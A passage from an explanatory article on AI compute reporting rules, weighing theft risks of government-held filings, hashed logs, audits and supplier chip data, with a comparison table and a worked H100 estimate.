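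The more serious drawback is that the reports could be stolen. The 2024 proposal would have given one government office the location of every very large American cluster, along with developers' accounts of how they protected their models. A hostile state would find that information very useful, and American agencies have been hacked before. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft traced to China got into the email of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department proposed the AI reporting rule a year later.

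ARI would keep filings confidential, hold them under security controls and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption would prevent competitors from obtaining trade secrets through those requests, but it wouldn't protect filings from hackers.

The government could reduce the risk of theft by holding less information. Under Koonin's plan, companies would keep the detailed records themselves and give officials access, so a thief would have to break into several companies to get what one government database would otherwise contain. A developer could also run its logs through a standard formula that produces a short code, and file only the code. Changing a single character in the logs would change the code, so an inspector could later tell whether anyone had altered them. The code would be useless to a thief, but it couldn't show that the logs were accurate when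 the developer made them.

### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways to build a reporting rule. Each of the last two includes the mandatory reports in the second.

| Actor | Voluntary reports | Mandatory reports | With independent audit | Matched with supplier data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative domestic laboratory | Mostly true, but hard to compare | True and comparable | Auditors catch mistakes | Officials catch mistakes about hardware cheaply |
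| Domestic developer that shades its figures | Flattering figures or none | Lowest total the wording allows, or a lie | Auditors catch many false totals | Exposes missing chips, but not disputed counting |
| Foreign company under a rival government | Whatever suits it | True if it values the market enough | Works only if it lets auditors in | Shows chips it bought or rented from suppliers that report |
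| Covert state or criminal programme | Nothing | Nothing, or a cover story | Nothing at sites nobody knows about | May show diverted chips or suspicious rentals; misses home-made chips and small runs |

Voluntary reports cost little, and honest companies may file good ones. But in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups argues that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow. The coalition wants compulsory, independent audits.

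Audits are most useful against a developer that understates its figures, because an auditor can read the logs and see which stages of training the developer left out. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. ARI would start with government examiners and bring in private ones only if enough qualified firms exist. Developers would pay their fees through a fund run by the regulator, and in the last phase the government would assign one of the two firms that examine each type of risk.

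Supplier data does the most to reveal foreign and covert actors because it does not depend on their honesty. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, recommended using it in a comment on the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. The comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), proposed that developers name the hardware behind each run, chip makers report large sales, and cloud companies report the chips in their data centres. Officials could then compare the three accounts. Later, records from the chips would provide a second check, and employees would have a confidential way to contradict their company's report.

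Chaudhry's chip register used the same cluster threshold as the government's proposal, so it would also have missed a site with 32,000 H100s. The chip makers' sales reports might have revealed such a site, but nobody has tested the scheme.

To see how the comparison would work, suppose suppliers report that a company bought 40,000 H100s and rented another 10,000, and the company declares one 90-day run on 32,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, the other 18,000 chips could have performed about 5.6 × 10^25 operations in that time. They may have been used to answer customers' questions, or not yet installed, but officials can now ask about them specifically and have a rough limit on what the company could be hiding. Officials might not know those chips existed without the suppliers' reports, and would have to ask about all 50,000 without the company's declaration.

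A government that can add only one other measure to mandatory reporting should therefore probably start with supplier data. An audit can improve the reports of companies that file, but supplier data can also point to a company that should have filed and did not. Auditors would then have a better idea of which records to ask for.
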